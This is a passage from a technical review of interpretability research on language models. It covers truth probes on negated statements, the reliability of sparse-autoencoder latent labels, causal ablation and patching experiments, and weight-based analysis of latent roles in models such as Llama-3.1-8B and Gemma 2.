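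Laubrock asked the models whether statements about cities were true or false, and read the activations two-thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token before the answer. At each stage of training, Laubrock fitted a new probe to affirmative statements and applied it to negated ones. The table gives the results as AUROC, converted from the study's sensitivity measure, d′.

| Measured on negated statements | OLMo 2 7B, base | OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | Apertus 1.5 8B, base | Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned |
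|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

In both base models, the affirmative probe still had the wrong sign on negated sentences well past the depth where it became correct in Llama-3.1-8B. Laubrock concludes that the probe's direction represented whether the city and country belong together, regardless of negation. After fine-tuning, the sign was correct in both models, though the result was only moderately strong in OLMo 2.

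Laubrock also suggests that the base models' answers followed this reversed direction, but did not test this statement by statement. The suggestion fits Apertus, whose answers put most pairs in the wrong order. It fits OLMo 2 less well, because its answers put more than two-thirds of pairs in the right order while the probe got most of them wrong. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2 answered almost perfectly, although the probe reached only 0.69. The affirmative probe therefore does not fully capture what the models use to answer.

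Laubrock makes a stronger claim from the middle row of the table, where probes trained on negated statements were perfect even in the base models. He argues that these models already represented the truth of negated statements but did not use it when answering. But when every statement in a set is negated, truth is the match with its sign reversed, so a probe could score 1.00 by detecting the match alone, even if the model never combined the fact with "not", as at the early stage of the invented example. Testing the claim would require a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together.

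Laubrock's experiments on fine-tuning are compatible with this other reading. In one experiment, Laubrock built hybrid models by joining the lower layers of either the base or the fine-tuned version to the upper layers of the other. OLMo 2 with its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one answered as well as the fully fine-tuned model. With 16 layers from the base model, the improvement was gone. In Apertus, too, most of the improvement depended on layers 9 to 16. All three models have 32 layers, and these are about the layers where the probe's sign changes in Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning may have added or strengthened the step that combines the fact with the negation.

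Patching between the two versions of OLMo 2 supports this. Laubrock replaced the base model's activations at the statement's tokens with those of the fine-tuned model. At layer 12, this produced 82% of the improvement in the answers, even though the later layers were still the base model's. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the effect doesn't depend on the model knowing the task when it reads the statement. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, not only how it uses that representation. In Apertus, the same replacement produced at most 23% of the improvement at any layer, while replacing the activations at the tokens after the statement produced 96% at layer 10.

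The directions in LLaMA-2-13B lined up in its later layers without fine-tuning, and the base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already answered the questions about negated statements perfectly. OLMo 3 became slightly worse at them after post-training. Whether a truth probe has the right sign therefore depends on the model and its training as well as the layer.

### The token and the question

Some of the difference between Laubrock's results and those for Llama-3.1-8B could come from where the researchers read the activations. Poulis and colleagues read them at the full stop of a standalone statement, whereas Laubrock used prompts that contained a question and ended with "Answer:".

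Poulis and colleagues tried a similar prompt, which began with "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For the simple, negated and combined facts, the truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found with the statement alone. When they removed only "Answer:", so that the prompt ended with the statement's full stop, the two sets of directions were closely aligned. So the choice of token at which researchers read the activations can matter as much as the question.

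At a token like "Answer:", a truth probe may also be detecting the answer the model is about to give. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would output "True" or "False", including when it was told to lie. The probes worked best around layer 14 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Under neutral instructions, Llama answered about 97% of affirmative and 94% of negated statements correctly, so a probe for truth and a probe for the coming answer would agree on almost every statement. When a statement stands alone, the model has no such answer to give at the end of it, so the full stop is the better place to test whether a direction represents truth.

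*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that a truth probe's output also often changes with surrounding sentences that are irrelevant to whether the statement is true, and that the kind of error depends on the layer, the model and the data. Anyone using a truth probe on negated statements therefore has to test it on such statements at the chosen layer and token, and again after any further training of the model.

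## When a single label misleads

In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction called "truth" can have the right sign for negated statements at layer 16 and the wrong one at layer 7. The labels on SAE latents carry a similar risk, and someone searching a catalogue may read nothing else. The argument against relying on them goes as follows:

1. Most labels come from the texts that activate a latent.
2. Users read a label as a statement of what the latent does in the model.
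3. What a latent does depends on its layer, even when the activating texts look alike.
4. A label can therefore be accurate about inputs and wrong about effects, or right at one layer and wrong at another.

### Writing and scoring labels

The standard labelling method starts from texts that activate the feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) took such labels from Neuronpedia and tested how well they describe latents in several open models.

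A label can also come from the decoder direction alone. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts that direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can then label new latents, including ones from other dictionaries, without any activating texts. But Suvorikova and colleagues proved that a latent's direction does not determine which inputs activate it, so such a label can describe those inputs only to the extent that directions and inputs are usually correlated.

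Most scores measure how well a label predicts activation. In the version that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passes if the latent's average peak activation is higher in the first five than in the other five.

A label that is too broad can easily pass this test. Suppose a latent is active on every "not" and is labeled "negated statements". Most sentences written to activate it would contain "not", and the neutral ones probably wouldn't, so the label would pass. A sentence containing the earlier phrase "not only cheap but good" would expose the error. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for such near misses by choosing sentences that resemble the activating ones.

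Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test latents that seem to represent reasoning. They suspect that some respond to cues that tend to accompany reasoning. They insert tokens into text to see what activates a latent, and use a language model to find counterexamples.

Even an accurate description of the inputs that activate a latent is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions or activation patterns stay fixed at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs.

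A latent's label also depends on which texts the catalogue has searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents from Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its collection activated them. They activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP outputs. In most cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single well-chosen token was enough.

### Labels that describe effects

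Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used two methods to label a latent from its effects. The first applies the logit lens to the decoder direction and gives a language model the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens. The second amplifies the latent on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

To test whether a label describes a latent's effects, the team steered the model with that latent and, separately, with two random latents. A language model then read the three sets of text and chose the one that best matched the label. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test, averaged over layers, with margins of error of about two to three points.

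| Evidence behind the label | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream: input / output | Gemma-2-2B, MLP: input / output | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 |
| Logit lens | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 |
| Logit changes after amplification | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
| All three kinds of evidence together | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
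| Three finished labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 |

For MLP latents in Gemma-2-2B, labels from activating texts described effects no better than guessing. For residual-stream latents, they did better than guessing but worse than labels based on effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, they did about as well on the output test as the best of the other single methods. How reliably a label from activating texts describes a latent's effects therefore varies widely between models and between parts of a model.

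Combining evidence about what activates a latent with evidence about which words it promotes usually helped on both tests. For example, one latent is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two descriptions together would lead a reader to expect phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The team also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents in Gemma-2-2B. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, the labels complemented each other or the logit-lens label was more general. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably less common among latents in general. Liu, Li and colleagues, who did not select latents in this way, found that the two descriptions usually expressed different concepts.

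### Why activations do not settle effects

There is also a mathematical reason why activating texts may not reveal what a latent does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that different models of the output can agree on every observed text and disagree about an intervention. A small invented example shows how:

```
observed activations:   (0, 0) and (1, 0)

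model 1:   output = a
model 2:   output = a + 5b        for an activation (a, b)
```

Both models give 0 for the first activation and 1 for the second. If a researcher adds (0, 1) to the activations, model 1's output stays the same and model 2's rises by 5. If the 5 in model 2 were −5, its output would fall instead, so the observations don't determine even the sign of the effect. Neither does any statistic computed only from the observed activations and outputs, such as a correlation or a probe weight. A label written from activating texts is based on no more information than these statistics are.

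The proof applies only when an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the observed texts do not vary. The interventions in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which compared at most eleven prompts at a time, almost always did this. A catalogue draws on many more texts, which leaves fewer such directions, so the proof may not fully apply to its labels.

Guo and colleagues tested predictions of a latent's effect by removing single latents in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and checking whether the answer became more or less likely. Predictions from activations, made with a linear probe, got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, got it right in 91% to 97%. The probe did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably in part because it read only the last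 token. It predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, which cannot match either an increase or a decrease.

For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the latent that ranked first on activation evidence barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. In a related result, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that how well latents separated concepts did not predict whether steering with them would affect other concepts.

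### Similar latents at different depths

It is harder to test the claim that effects depend on depth even when the activating texts look alike. Ronge and colleagues' three coffee latents had the same label and different effects, but they also activated differently on the same text.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* provides broader evidence by removing latents that each correspond to one token, such as a name. This lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing comparable latents did in 178 of the 208 layers tested. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was far larger in the last quarter of the layers than in the first:

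| Type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B | First quarter of the layers | Last quarter of the layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.020 | 0.262 | 13 |
| BatchTopK | 0.006 | 0.182 | 30 |

In Gemma-3-1B, the drop was only 3 to 4 times as large in the last quarter. But removing an early latent caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as removing a late one. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because a typical layer in the first quarter of these models has at least seven times as many layers after it as a typical layer in the last quarter.

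The study selected latents by how closely their decoder directions matched token embeddings, not by their activating texts. It also compared averages over different tokens, so it does not show how one feature's effect changes with depth. The "panic" latents in GPT-2 small would make a cleaner test, since they are active on nearly the same tokens in layers 0 to 5. If removing them one at a time had different effects, depth would be the most likely explanation.

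A latent's role depends on the dictionary as well as the layer. In 627 comparisons between latents for the same token in the same Gemma model, BatchTopK latents influenced later layers more than Gemma Scope latents did. A label that correctly describes a latent's role in one dictionary may therefore be wrong for its counterpart in another.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a latent's role in the model's weights, without running any text through the model. They multiply the latent's directions by four of the model's matrices:

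```
tokens it recognises:      encoder direction × token embeddings
tokens it promotes:        decoder direction × output matrix
what it makes a position
look for:                  decoder direction × next layer's query matrix
how it attracts attention
to a position:             decoder direction × next layer's key matrix
```

A latent counts as *semantic* on the input or output side if the ten highest-scoring tokens on that side have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest. The attention roles depend on how each head in the next layer would distribute attention if every position contained a single latent. A *query specialist* gives more than 95% of its attention in at least one head to ten latents. A *key hub* receives, in at least one head, an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten latents that attend to it most. One latent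 can belong to several categories.

| Category | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic on the input side | common in early and late layers, rarer in the middle | very common in the first layers, almost absent after the first third |
| Semantic on the output side | common in early and late layers, rarer in the middle | almost absent in the first layers, over 50% in the last |
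| Query specialists and key hubs | present at every depth, with numbers that rise and fall every two layers | present at every depth, without this alternation |

The two-layer rhythm matches the design of Gemma 2, whose layers alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text.

The models differ on the semantic categories because Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Gemma 2, has separate matrices for reading tokens and for scoring them as outputs. Early latents in Llama-3.1-8B therefore mostly recognise tokens, and late ones mostly promote them. Arad and colleagues had called for evidence from another model family, and this is some of it. In Gemma 2, a logit-lens label for an early latent may name the tokens the latent recognises rather than the tokens it promotes.

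Liu and Deng checked the categories by removing latents. Removing a latent that is semantic on the output side changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic latent with a similar decoder norm produced a median change of at most 0.13. At the median, removing a query specialist changed its head's attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable latent. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

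The shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. In the Gemma models, changing the cutoffs moved the average share of latents that are semantic on the output side between about 10% and 50%, although the pattern across layers stayed nearly the same. The spelling criterion also makes "semantic" a narrow term. A latent that promotes "metal" and "silver" would probably fail this criterion, even though its meaning is obvious.

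The attention roles are harder to express in a label. Suppose a latent is active on "not" and acts as a key hub, so that later positions attend to that word. The label "negation" would correctly describe the latent's inputs, and a list of the tokens it promotes might be meaningless. Neither would show that the latent's main effect is to direct attention.

### Three replies

Dictionaries index latents by layer, so a label for "latent 25827 at layer 22" implies nothing about layer 5. Labels in circuit diagrams, which show how latents influence one another, therefore don't confuse layers as long as each latent keeps its layer number. But the number gives only the latent's location. An arrow in the diagram means that one latent affects another, and a label that describes the inputs that activate a latent doesn't support conclusions about its effects.

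Some dictionaries don't tie each latent to a single layer. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) train one dictionary on the middle half of the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each input, a small router selects which layer's vector the dictionary will encode, so the same latent can describe layer 5 for one input and layer 10 for another. Its label has to hold for every layer the router might select.

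Another reply is that many features pass through layers unchanged, so their labels can stay the same. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* gives this some support. In GPT-2 small, 87% of the latents at layer 0 had no match at layer 1, but 60% to 70% persisted from one layer to the next after that. In the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, fewer than 5% lacked a match. These figures are more favourable than the correlation-based estimate for GPT-2 small, partly because a cosine similarity of 0.3 was enough to count as a match.

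If a latent stays active on the same inputs across layers, its label can be reused for monitoring, where the aim is to detect something in the text. This persistence is a much weaker reason to reuse the label for steering. Single-token latents persist better than most, yet removing them has very different effects in early and late layers of Gemma-2-2B.

The most practical reply is that a rough label is enough for search. Someone browsing 16,000 latents for candidates can check the activating texts before relying on a label, so a slightly wrong one does little harm. But searching by input labels can miss latents, such as the one that helps Llama-3.1-8B answer "metal" after "not a gas".

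A rough label can also be a good starting point for monitoring. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes a latent at layer 31 of Qwen3.6-27B that separates known entities from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering with a single latent, however, did not make the model any better at refusing questions about unknown entities and answering those about known ones. The label "unknown entity" may therefore be good enough for a monitor but mislead someone who wants to reduce false answers. The monitor still needs testing on the kind of text it will be used on, since one of the coffee latents was also active on "coffin".

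A rough label is enough for steering only when the inputs that activate a feature are a good guide to its effects, as seems to be the case for topics such as baseball. The inputs can mislead when a feature responds to a single word. For example, Arad and colleagues' "primary" latent made the model write "school".

### What a fuller label would record

Most of these errors occur because a short label leaves out information. A fuller record would name the model, the dictionary and the layer, and would give the token position, the activating inputs, the promoted tokens, the tested causal effect and the range of layers over which researchers have checked the description. The table gives such records for three items from Zhou and colleagues' study of Llama-3.1-8B, with "blank" where the evidence is missing.

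| Field | Early item | Middle item | Late item |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | a direction that separates "not" from "indeed" | what attention adds after "not a gas" | latent 25827 of an SAE for MLP outputs |
| Likely short label | negation | solid | metals |
| Layer | 4 | about 14 | 22 |
| Token position | last token of the negated phrase | last token of the prompt | last token of the prompt |
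| Activating inputs | prompts with "not"; other forms of negation blank | the study's prompts about gases; ordinary text blank | a prompt about things that are not gases; ordinary text blank |
| Promoted tokens | blank | "solid" | "metal", "silver" and a similar word |
| Tested causal effect | blank | blocking attention near this layer lowers accuracy on negated prompts; effect of the "solid" signal alone blank | calculated contribution to the correct answer; effect of removing the latent blank |
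| Layers checked | all 32, readable from layer 4 | 10 to 18, with most matches at 14 | blank beyond layer 22 |

The early item is a probe direction, the middle one is the output of a whole attention layer, and only the late one is an SAE latent, so they are not one feature changing its role from layer to layer. They would also have three different short labels, although all of them help to process the same "not".

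The causal fields have the most gaps. The translation experiment by Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues doesn't fill the blank for the early item, because it used a different vector in a different version of Llama-3.1-8B. For the middle item, the blocked attention layers may carry other information that the model needs for its answer.

To fill in the blank for the late item, researchers would have to remove latent 25827 both on negated prompts and on ordinary text that activates it. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes a statistical procedure for such experiments. Researchers compare runs with and without a latent and can stop after any number of comparisons, and the procedure limits the share of false positives when they test many latents at once. If removing latent 25827 lowered the logit of "silver" as much in a text about jewellery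 as after "not a gas", "metals" would accurately describe its effect, and its connection with negation would come from the prompt rather than the latent.
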